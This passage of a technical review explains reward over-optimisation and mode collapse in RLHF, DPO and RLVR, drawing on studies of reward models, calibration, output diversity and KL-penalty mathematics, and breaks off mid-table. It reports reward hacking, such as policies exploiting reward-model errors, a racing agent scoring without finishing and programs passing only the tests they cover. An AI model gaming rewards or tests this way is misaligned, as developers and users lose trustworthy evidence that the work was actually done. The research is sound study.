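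In those ordinary cases the penalty limits how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without the penalty, and when they added it, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. They warn that these results could depend on their training settings. The penalty is useful to a developer who knows roughly where quality peaks, but finding the peak requires some measure of quality other than the reward model.

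Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the catastrophic case, but it can create a new error where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would no longer treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

### More comparisons and several reward models

More data should let a developer optimise further, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out by how much. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

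$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is simple. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses, so they can't do better than reveal the best of those, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws rises. Even if every response were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this ceiling by only 37%. A KL budget much larger than $\log(pM)$ gives the policy room to exploit errors and no information with which to improve.

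Aouad and colleagues checked this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. They selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, rather than training a policy, and used no human labels.

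Another approach is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and distrust responses on which they disagree. Suppose three reward models score an ordinary good answer at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and a strange one at 3.0, 0.5 and −1.0. A developer using only the first model would choose the strange answer, but taking the lowest of the three scores would favour the ordinary one. This works when the models make different mistakes outside their training data. If raters favoured long answers, all three models will learn to score long answers highly, and the lowest score will be as misleading as the highest. Aouad and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, say that such ensembles can reduce the damage. According to the title of one paper they cite, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", meaning the exploitation of errors in a reward.

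### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

The obvious remedy for a reward model that fails on new kinds of response is to collect comparisons of those responses and retrain it. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula gives

$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b \log k),$$

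so retraining adds $b\,d\log k$. They did not measure this. The estimate is also generous, because short rounds rely on the part of the formula near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite and where Gao and colleagues say that it probably doesn't hold. Taken literally, it promises unlimited quality to anyone who retrains often enough.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how retraining the reward model can fail. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Retraining corrects those scores, but by then the policy has moved to other responses that are also scored too highly. Since the policy supplies the training data, the reward model is always trained mostly on the kinds of responses the policy was recently producing.

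In one very small simulation, a "response" was a point in a ten-dimensional space, and true quality fell with distance from a single best point. The reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy moved towards higher predicted reward and produced five new points. The reward model received the exact true quality of those points and trained on the latest 50. The policy approached the best point at first, then drifted away from it.

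Gauthier and colleagues repeated the simulation with different settings, using five random seeds for each. Widening the reward model's layers to 256 units largely removed the collapse. Training it on all the data it had received also brought the policy close to the best point. But increasing the number of recent points it kept from 1 to 500 did not consistently help. This makes sense because 500 points cover only the latest 100 rounds, whereas the full history eventually contains 20,000 points and includes the regions the policy left long ago.

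The lesson for developers would be to keep old comparisons when adding new ones, which takes little effort. But the simulation is weak evidence about language models, because it has only ten dimensions and its reward model receives perfect scores instead of noisy comparisons.

Gauthier and colleagues also propose a correction that lowers the reward of responses the reward model currently overrates, particularly those that would most change the reward model during retraining. They tested it on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another AI model to judge the answers on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Leaving out ties, the corrected model beat ordinary iterative RLHF on 63% of questions. But this version required knowing the true preferences while selecting responses, which would make a reward model unnecessary. The practical version estimates the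 errors from changes in the reward model between updates. In one training run, it had a slight advantage, winning on 242 questions, losing on 201 and tying on 374.

### DPO, RLAIF and RLVR

DPO has no separate reward model to over-optimise, but Aouad and colleagues report that earlier work found the same rise and fall in quality with direct methods of this kind. One possible reason is that the DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the chosen response has changed relative to that of the rejected one, so both can fall. If training reduces the chosen response from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 20% to 1%, the loss improves, but 29 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared. Standard DPO collects no judgements of those responses, so any bad ones go undetected. A developer can reduce the risk by sampling from the new model and collecting fresh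 comparisons, as in iterated RLHF.

RLAIF doesn't avoid over-optimisation either. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both took their comparisons from an AI model, so strictly speaking they measured a form of AI feedback. But AI labels cost less, so developers can compare far more responses and keep comparing them as the policy changes. A developer can even skip the proxy reward model and have the AI judge score every response during training. That removes the errors the proxy makes in copying the judge, but the policy then optimises against the judge's own errors.

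RLVR has no learned reward model to fail on unfamiliar text, and a reward of 0 or 1 can't have a heavy tail. The checking program can still measure the wrong thing, and this problem is older than RLHF for language models. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which an agent learned to score highly in a racing game without finishing the course. In a more recent example, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. Gauthier and colleagues cite work from 2026 on preventing reward hacking under verifiable rewards as well as human feedback, so researchers evidently don't regard the problem as solved.

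The amount of over-optimisation to expect under RLVR depends on the check. Matching the known answer to a mathematics problem leaves little to exploit besides lucky guesses and bad reasoning that reaches the right number. A handful of unit tests leaves much more, because a program can pass them by handling only the cases they cover. More raters or a larger reward model would not fix this. The developer has to write better tests and keep some of them out of training to see whether the policy has learned to solve the problem or only to pass the tests used in training.

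## Mode collapse: the observations and the dispute over their cause

A model with mode collapse gives too few different answers, even if each one is good. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question will rarely notice, but someone who asks for twenty story ideas, or samples a hundred solutions to keep the best, may find that most are the same. Critics have blamed RLHF for this since 2022, although OpenAI had not used RLHF to train the model that started the dispute.

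### The observations of November 2022

The phrase "mode collapse" spread among alignment researchers through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. janus compared davinci, a GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When janus repeatedly asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied in almost the same words each time that there is no one answer to this question. It often gave a single candidate for the next token a probability above 99%. The base model's continuations varied widely.

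janus first suspected that OpenAI's training examples had taught the model an evasive reply to controversial questions. Random numbers were harder to explain in this way. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Other prompts often produced a different favourite, usually 33 or 42, with a probability of anywhere from 10% to 70%. People are also bad at picking random numbers, so a model that imitates people should be somewhat biased. But text-davinci-002 was biased even when the prompt described the roll of a fair die. There was one exception. When the prompt imitated a session with the programming language Python, text-davinci-002's numbers were more evenly spread than davinci's.

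The obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities used to sample the next token. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At 1.4, janus saw little change. At 1.9, the text soon became nonsense, but it followed the usual answer until the first nonsensical word.

Suppose that a model gives its favourite token a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives 0.1% each, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens one in ten billion each. (These numbers are invented.)

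| Temperature | Favourite | Sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.0005% |
| 1.4 | 93% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 17% | 18% |

At a temperature high enough to give the sensible alternatives a reasonable chance, more than one token in six is nonsense, which is enough to ruin any reply. Discarding the least likely tokens before sampling would remove the nonsense here, but the most likely token would still have a 79% chance at a temperature of 1.9.

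### The correction and the retest

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Within about two weeks, several people told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated outputs, so human judgements had still shaped the model. janus changed the title and apologised for spreading the mistake, but did not retract the observations.

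In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, another post from Conjecture, repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The collapse to 97 did not appear. The post measured entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same number and about 6.7 bits when it spreads its probability evenly over all 101 numbers. Across two prompts from janus and two new ones that imitated a computer terminal, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the other models.

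The post suggested that supervised fine-tuning was a more likely cause than RLHF, because ordinary fine-tuning usually has no KL penalty. It also considered whether text-davinci-002 had learned the behavior from examples written by earlier RLHF models. If so, text-davinci-003 should have shown it too.

The test used only a handful of prompts, all with numbers as answers, and OpenAI had not disclosed how else the two models differed. Its most striking result was that davinci, the presumed base model, had the lowest entropy on one prompt. That result became weaker after commenters pointed out that davinci was not the base of either newer model. The test refutes the claim that RLHF always produces the collapse janus saw, but it doesn't show that RLHF preserves variety in longer answers.

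### Variety of wording and variety of content

Gwern, a writer who had generated a lot of poetry with these models, was unconvinced. In a comment under *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, Gwern reported that text-davinci-003 wrote only greeting-card verse, whereas text-davinci-002 could vary its topics and even switch to other forms. By this account, text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, was the more collapsed of the two, the opposite of what the entropy test suggested.

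Gwern proposed that next-token entropy was the wrong measure of mode collapse. A strong chess player facing a weak one may have many good moves, all of which lead to a win. Similarly, the over-optimised model could have had many plausible options for each word even though its stories all ended in wedding parties.

Suppose one model writes a ten-word poem by choosing each word from four equally likely synonyms. Its entropy is 2 bits per word, and it can write over a million different poems, but they all mean the same thing. Another model also writes a ten-word poem, but its first word picks one of eight equally likely topics and determines the rest. Its entropy averages 0.3 bits per word, but it can write eight poems on different topics.

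Gwern suggested comparing whole responses by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The post's author had already tried this and given up, because plainly similar completions had embeddings that were far apart. Researchers have since settled on several measures, each of which misses something different.

| Measure | What researchers compute | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
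| Next-token entropy | How widely the model spreads probability over the next token | Sameness of content behind varied wording |
| Distinct word sequences | How many different short sequences of words a set of responses contains, adjusted for length | The same |
| Embedding distance | The average distance in meaning between pairs of responses | Different ideas that share a topic and format |
| Logical diversity | How often responses contradict or imply each other, according to another model | Responses that differ without contradicting each other |
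| Vendi score | The effective number of different responses, based on embeddings: 1 if all 16 are identical, 16 if they are unrelated | The same as embedding distance |

EleutherAI's *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* supports Gwern's distinction. It measured the diversity of next-token predictions and of finished outputs separately, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. A model can therefore look collapsed on one measure and diverse on another, and both results can be correct.

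### The GPT-4 calibration result

Shortly after the retest, OpenAI published the technical report showing that GPT-4 had lost calibration. The retest's author acknowledged that this was a case of an RLHF model having lower entropy. When sampled, a calibrated model that is 70% confident in an answer gives that answer about 70% of the time. If training pushes the figure to 95% without adding to the model's knowledge, its answers become less varied and less informative about its uncertainty.

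The GPT-4 result became the standard citation for this effect, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still uses it to argue that both instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration. But comparing a base model with a finished one can't show which stage caused the harm. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separated the stages in one small open model, Mistral 7B. The base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes the difference to the training loss, which rewards accurate probabilities in pretraining and SFT but not in DPO.

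Post-training doesn't always worsen calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models were better calibrated than the base models at every size tested. Where calibration does get worse, the conversation format may be part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had tested instruction-tuned models only in a chat. In work cited by *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, such models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it. GPT-4's loss of calibration is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of RLHF in general.

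### A controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF

To avoid guessing about OpenAI's models, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They kept versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. For instruction-following, they used another group's released models.

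GPT-4, used in place of human judges, rated the RLHF models above the SFT models on both tasks, including on inputs unlike the training data. When the summarisers moved from Reddit posts to news articles, RLHF and SFT lost about the same amount of quality, so RLHF stayed ahead but was no more robust to the change. On instructions with several steps, the hardest new test, RLHF lost much less quality than SFT.

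To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of a post were much more alike than the SFT summaries in both wording and meaning, but logical diversity hardly differed. They then compared one summary from each post to see whether the model wrote the same way regardless of the post. The RLHF summaries were slightly less varied here too. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model showed no such loss, which suggests that the reward model alone doesn't explain it.

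The evidence on diversity comes almost entirely from tests on short summaries. In early tests on instruction-following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between the models. They suspected that their measures, which suit responses of about a sentence, were at fault, and did not investigate further. They also compared RLHF only with SFT, so their results don't show how much diversity SFT had already removed.

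Raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, lowered quality, as expected, but it also lowered diversity. This is odd, because with a large enough β the best policy is the SFT model, with all its diversity. Developers evidently can't treat β as a simple control for diversity.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues could include the base model because Olmo 3's checkpoints were released. They drew 16 responses per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks ranging from school mathematics to fiction. They followed two lines of models, Think, which reasons before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. The table shows how much each training stage changed semantic diversity, measured by embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

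| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

SFT removed more diversity than any other stage in both Think and Instruct, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of mode collapse. The Think examples came from just two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss of diversity to the similarity of those models' answers. Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. DPO then removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little left.

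The two lines differ in starting point as well as data, so the comparison is less clean than the table suggests. The developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model that had already lost 62%, so a second round of SFT on broader data must have restored about 24 points, leaving a net loss of 38%. It is encouraging that fine-tuning can restore variety.

The responses lost variety in meaning, with the Vendi score falling from about 3.4 effectively different responses out of 16 to about 1.8, while variety in wording held steady or rose. In creative writing, Think's wording diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Gwern had described this pattern. Skipping the reasoning restored variety in Think's answers only slightly, and only in fiction and in following format instructions.

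The reinforcement-learning figures are weak evidence about RLHF, because the Olmo 3 developers used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The averages also hide variation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity. But they scored 50–61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model, so the training had not changed their accuracy much either.

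DPO is the stage in this study closest to RLHF, because both train on preferences. Its effect on Instruct suggests that preference training can remove a lot of variety from a model that still has some. However, a GPT model judged some of those preferences, so the study doesn't show whether human preferences alone would have had the same effect.

### Lost errors and lost correct answers

A model that stops making mistakes will usually become less varied, and that loss of diversity is not a problem. Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks where a program can check the answer to separate this loss from a loss of diversity among correct responses. They measured the diversity of all the responses, then of the correct ones alone.

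Suppose that a base model answers a question 16 times and gets 8 right. Two correct answers differ by 0.2 on average, and any other pair differs by 0.4. The table compares it with two trained models that get all 16 right. (These numbers are invented.)

| Model | Diversity of all answers | Diversity of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Trained, keeps every kind of correct answer | 0.20 | 0.20 |
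| Trained, keeps fewer kinds of correct answer | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first trained model lost 0.15 in overall diversity, all of it from errors. The second lost 0.25, of which 0.10 (40%) was a real narrowing of its correct answers.

For Olmo 3, this share ranged from 83% on a test of following format instructions to under 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It was 57–64% in mathematics and 38% on another set of programming problems. The HumanEval figure may be too low, because a measure of program structure suggested that Think's correct solutions were also rather alike. Karouzos and colleagues cite Lake, Choi and Durrett for the view that the apparent collapse is only quality control, and conclude that this is true for some tasks but not others.

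A narrower range of correct answers matters when a developer draws many samples. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24% but Think's by only 0.4%, because Think gave nearly the same answer every time. This did little harm, since Think was right 93% of the time on a single attempt and the base model remained less accurate even with voting. On HumanEval, the lack of variety was a disadvantage over repeated attempts. Think solved more problems than Instruct on the first attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%).

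Sameness is worst when the favourite answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate.

### Sameness across different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that switching chatbots may not give users much more variety. The study collected 50 responses from each of 25 leading models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were almost as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

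Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Using responses supplied by Jiang and colleagues, they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for pairs of responses from a single model, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different ideas, a much smaller excess than the original comparison implied. Jiang and colleagues also say in the current version of *Artificial Hivemind* that the unrelated pairs only give a sense of the scale.

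The reanalysis makes the models look more alike in their choice of metaphor. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90% of responses and weaving in about 3%, with a long tail of rare alternatives. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether people would give more varied answers than the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but abandoned the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

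Neither study identifies the cause. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment training, memorisation and training on other models' outputs as possibilities. Their work on reward models suggests one way RLHF could contribute. They had 25 people rate each response, and found that reward models agreed less with the average human rating among responses of similar quality. Some of this drop is inevitable, since correlations fall in any group whose members differ little. But if a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, the policy will learn to prefer it. If several developers train on similar preferences, their models could end up with the same favourite. Nobody has tested this by comparing the models before and after RLHF.

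### What RLHF itself contributes

The best evidence against RLHF proper is still the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, because it used human comparisons, a learned reward model and reinforcement learning, and measured variety before and after the reinforcement learning. It supports the limited claim that RLHF can make a model's short summaries much more alike than SFT alone does. The Olmo 3 and Mistral results extend part of this claim to DPO. They don't support the broader claim that chatbots are repetitive because of RLHF, since SFT on examples from a few sources can remove as much variety or more.

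Dropping preference training from a pipeline like Think's would recover almost no variety, while dropping it from one like Instruct's might preserve a fair amount, with somewhat lower quality. A better test would start with one base model and one SFT model, train the SFT model against a reward model trained on human comparisons, and measure long and short responses at each stage. Researchers could then see whether human preferences narrow a model's content more than an AI judge's preferences do. It is a separate question why an objective with no term for variety should reduce it, and the answer depends on the mathematics of that objective.

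### When narrowing does harm

Narrowing is mostly deliberate. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) criticise the side effects of post-training but accept that it is supposed to make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare. Christiano doubts whether lower entropy is bad, and that doubt is reasonable for questions that have a best answer.

His point is weaker for requests that have no best answer. In Olmo 3's creative writing, an AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's over 97% of the time, while the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. This helps a reader who wants one story but may not help a writer who wants a choice of plots. Karouzos and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who wrote or brainstormed with language models produced less varied work. This gives some support to the fear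 that models' sameness will spread to their users, but it doesn't show that RLHF is responsible. On questions about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity as measured by embeddings, which can't show whether any opinions disappeared or which ones.

A narrow default does less harm if users can get something else by asking. Text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers fairly evenly when the prompt looked like a Python session, so it had not entirely lost the ability to do so. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five reworded requests for metaphors, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among responses with an identifiable idea, the strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been chance. The researchers did not assess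 the metaphors' quality.

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training can also remove this way out. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of each pair, then tested them on new questions. With SFT, the models soon chose that side almost every time, which the researchers call default collapse. With further training, the models also lost steerability, choosing the trained side even when told to answer from the other side. RLHF on Llama 3.1 and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini had the same two effects, and weakening the KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse. When writing in their own words, models could still argue for the other side further into training, but this ability eventually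 declined too.

When shown both answers and asked which one expressed the other side's view, the models increasingly chose the wrong one. They mostly hadn't learned to refuse. After the researchers briefly trained the Llama models on only that recognition task, the models' ability to follow instructions from either side rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and they largely kept their trained default. The recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions, which may account for some of the recovery.

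The training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, and commercial developers combine many goals, so the same loss may be much smaller in a deployed chatbot. But the experiment gives developers something more useful to measure than entropy, which is how well a model follows requests for a different answer. If a model recommends the same good meat dish to everyone, a vegan can ask for another recipe, but is worse off if training has also weakened the model's ability to follow that request.

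## Why the training objective narrows what a model says

The RLHF objective combines an average reward with a KL penalty. A policy can always raise its average reward by dropping answers that score below the best, so the reward favours a single answer, while the penalty favours the reference model's distribution of answers. Variety can also disappear among answers that the reward model scores the same. This loss needs a separate explanation because the objective's exact solution rules it out.

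### Without a KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, however small its lead. Suppose three poems about goldfish score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98. A policy that writes each of them a third of the time earns 0.99 on average, while one that writes only the first earns 1.00, and no other policy does as well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If several responses tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them earns the same reward, including always giving the same one.

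Korbak and colleagues point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and training tried every possible response, the best policy would still write the same poem every time. They argue that variety matters even for translations and summaries, where one good output might seem enough, because the spread of a model's outputs shows how uncertain it is, and methods such as majority voting depend on that spread.

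Real training can stop far short of this optimum. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, yet it barely changed average diversity.

### With a KL penalty

With the penalty, the exact solution gives the odds between any two responses to a prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}.$$

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap in reward is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, so the policy's odds in favour of A are $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. If β is 1, the odds are 7 to 3 and the policy matches the raters. If β is 0.1, they are $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1.

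Suppose instead that raters are evenly split and the reference model gives A 70% and B 30%. The rewards are equal, so the exponential is 1 for any β.

| $\beta$ | Share of A: 70% of raters prefer it, reference model 50/50 | Share of A: raters evenly split, reference model 70/30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 70% |
| 0.01 | almost exactly 100% | 70% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two responses, for both RLHF and DPO. They report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100.

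This exaggeration of majorities matters most where people disagree for good reasons. In one example, people are asked for the best way to reduce income inequality, and 55% favour a higher minimum wage while 20%, 15% and 10% favour three other answers. If the reference model gives the four answers equal probability and pairwise choices follow these shares, training with a β of 0.1 raises the probability of the minimum wage answer above 99.99%.

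This narrowing can also make a model worse at solving problems. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. A model that tries coordinates 40% of the time will almost certainly do so at least once in 16 attempts. A model trained with a β of 0.1 tries them 1.7% of the time, and its chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts is about 24%.

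Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes want this exaggeration. If 70% of raters choose the correct answer and the other 30% are mistaken, a policy that gives the correct answer 99.98% of the time has removed almost all of the raters' errors. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the Anthropic dataset used for some of the experiments, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. A developer can't tell from the comparisons alone which disagreements to preserve.

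Slocum and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that RLHF will choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even when people barely care which one a writer uses. With a 51–49 split in preferences, their formula implies that the model would choose the favourite 60% of the time at a β of 0.1, and 98% of the time only if β fell to 0.01. Still, a neural network will rarely give two synonyms exactly the same score, and a small β magnifies these arbitrary differences as much as it magnifies real preferences.

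A published proof appears to contradict this. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to write faulty steps in mathematical arguments and another to catch them. They wanted the first model's mistakes to stay varied, and they prove in an appendix that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse". The proof is that an exponential is always positive, so any response with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability after training.

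The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the probability is nonzero. Answer B in the first example has a probability of 0.02% at a β of 0.1. At a β of 0.01, that falls to less than one in a trillion trillion trillion, so nobody will ever see it. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the policy concentrates near the highest-scoring responses as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

The exact solution can't explain why the summaries became less varied when Kirk and colleagues raised β, so something else must have affected those runs.

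### A preference for typical answers

In the second example, the ratio stayed at 70 to 30 because the rewards were equal. But raters may not rate equally good answers equally. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the prompting method Verbalized Sampling in 2025, attribute mode collapse to typicality bias, a preference for familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises their finding that raters tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are matched for correctness.

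Suppose that a response's reward is its quality $q(y)$ plus a small bonus for typicality, $a \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Putting this into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + a/\beta}\; e^{\,q(y)/\beta}.$$

The bonus raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than one, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones of equal quality. If A and B are again equally good and start at 70% and 30%, with $a = 0.1$, raters would choose A only 52% of the time, a preference few developers would notice. A's share would still rise from 70% to 84% at a β of 0.1, and to 99.99% at a β of 0.01.

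Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove raters' preference for typical responses, because most raters share it, and DPO and best-of-N inherit it. This preference isn't clearly a mistake. When two responses are equally correct, the more typical one can be easier to read. Raters who choose it for that reason are rewarding something useful, although this defence is weaker for a joke than for an explanation of tax law.

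### Rare answers that stay rare

Equal rewards preserve the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so variety suffers if that ratio starts out lopsided. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time, by an unusual one 0.3% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. If a program rewards both methods equally and β is very small, the errors disappear and the best policy uses the common method 99% of the time and the unusual one 1%.

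The unusual method has become three times as frequent, but someone sampling the model will still see the same solution almost every time. The target distribution itself has a single peak, so this is the result of training working as intended. *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, a 2026 ICLR paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, likewise attributes the collapse to the objective.

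### Policies a model can't represent

The exact solution is the best of all possible policies, but a neural network may be unable to represent it. Dymetman (2026) examines this case in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, using a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest, as in RLVR. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy becomes the reference model with its invalid answers removed and the valid ones kept in their original proportions. To match that policy, a network has to get the probabilities right at every point where one valid answer diverges from another, which is much harder than memorising a single valid answer. When β is small, even a slight gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety, so the best policy the network can represent may be one that gives the same answers repeatedly.

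Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last digits match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences and in about 35% of the reference model's output. The model in training generates the last digit based only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first. The effective number of sequences in the table is the exponential of the entropy.

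| $\beta$ | Effective number of sequences | Most common sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 000 (99.6%) |

The ideal policy has an effective number of about 7. Dymetman shows that the same limited model could have come much closer to it if training had minimised the KL divergence in the other direction, from the ideal policy to the model, which penalises the model for missing valid answers. The resulting model keeps far more variety, but only 39% of its sequences are valid. That is hardly better than before training, so the collapsed model is more useful to anyone who needs a valid sequence.

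Dymetman calls the link between a small β and collapse a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. A large language model is far more flexible than one that forgets its first digit, so the effect on real chatbots could be much smaller. But flexibility may not be enough to prevent collapse. When he gave the model access to both earlier digits, so that it could represent the ideal policy, it still collapsed under ordinary gradient ascent at small values of β.

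### How common answers gain during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how training itself can favour one of two equally good answers. They analyse a simple model that has one adjustable number for each complete answer and learns by exact gradient ascent on expected reward, without a KL penalty. Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$, and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. Then

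$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j.$$

Training multiplies each answer's update by that answer's probability, so the more common of two equally good answers gains probability faster. Suppose a model gives a good answer A 50% of the time, an equally good answer B 25% of the time and a wrong answer the other 25%. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, A and B both have an advantage of 0.25, but A's update is 0.125 and B's is only 0.0625.

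| Wrong answers remaining | A's share of the correct answers |
|---|---|
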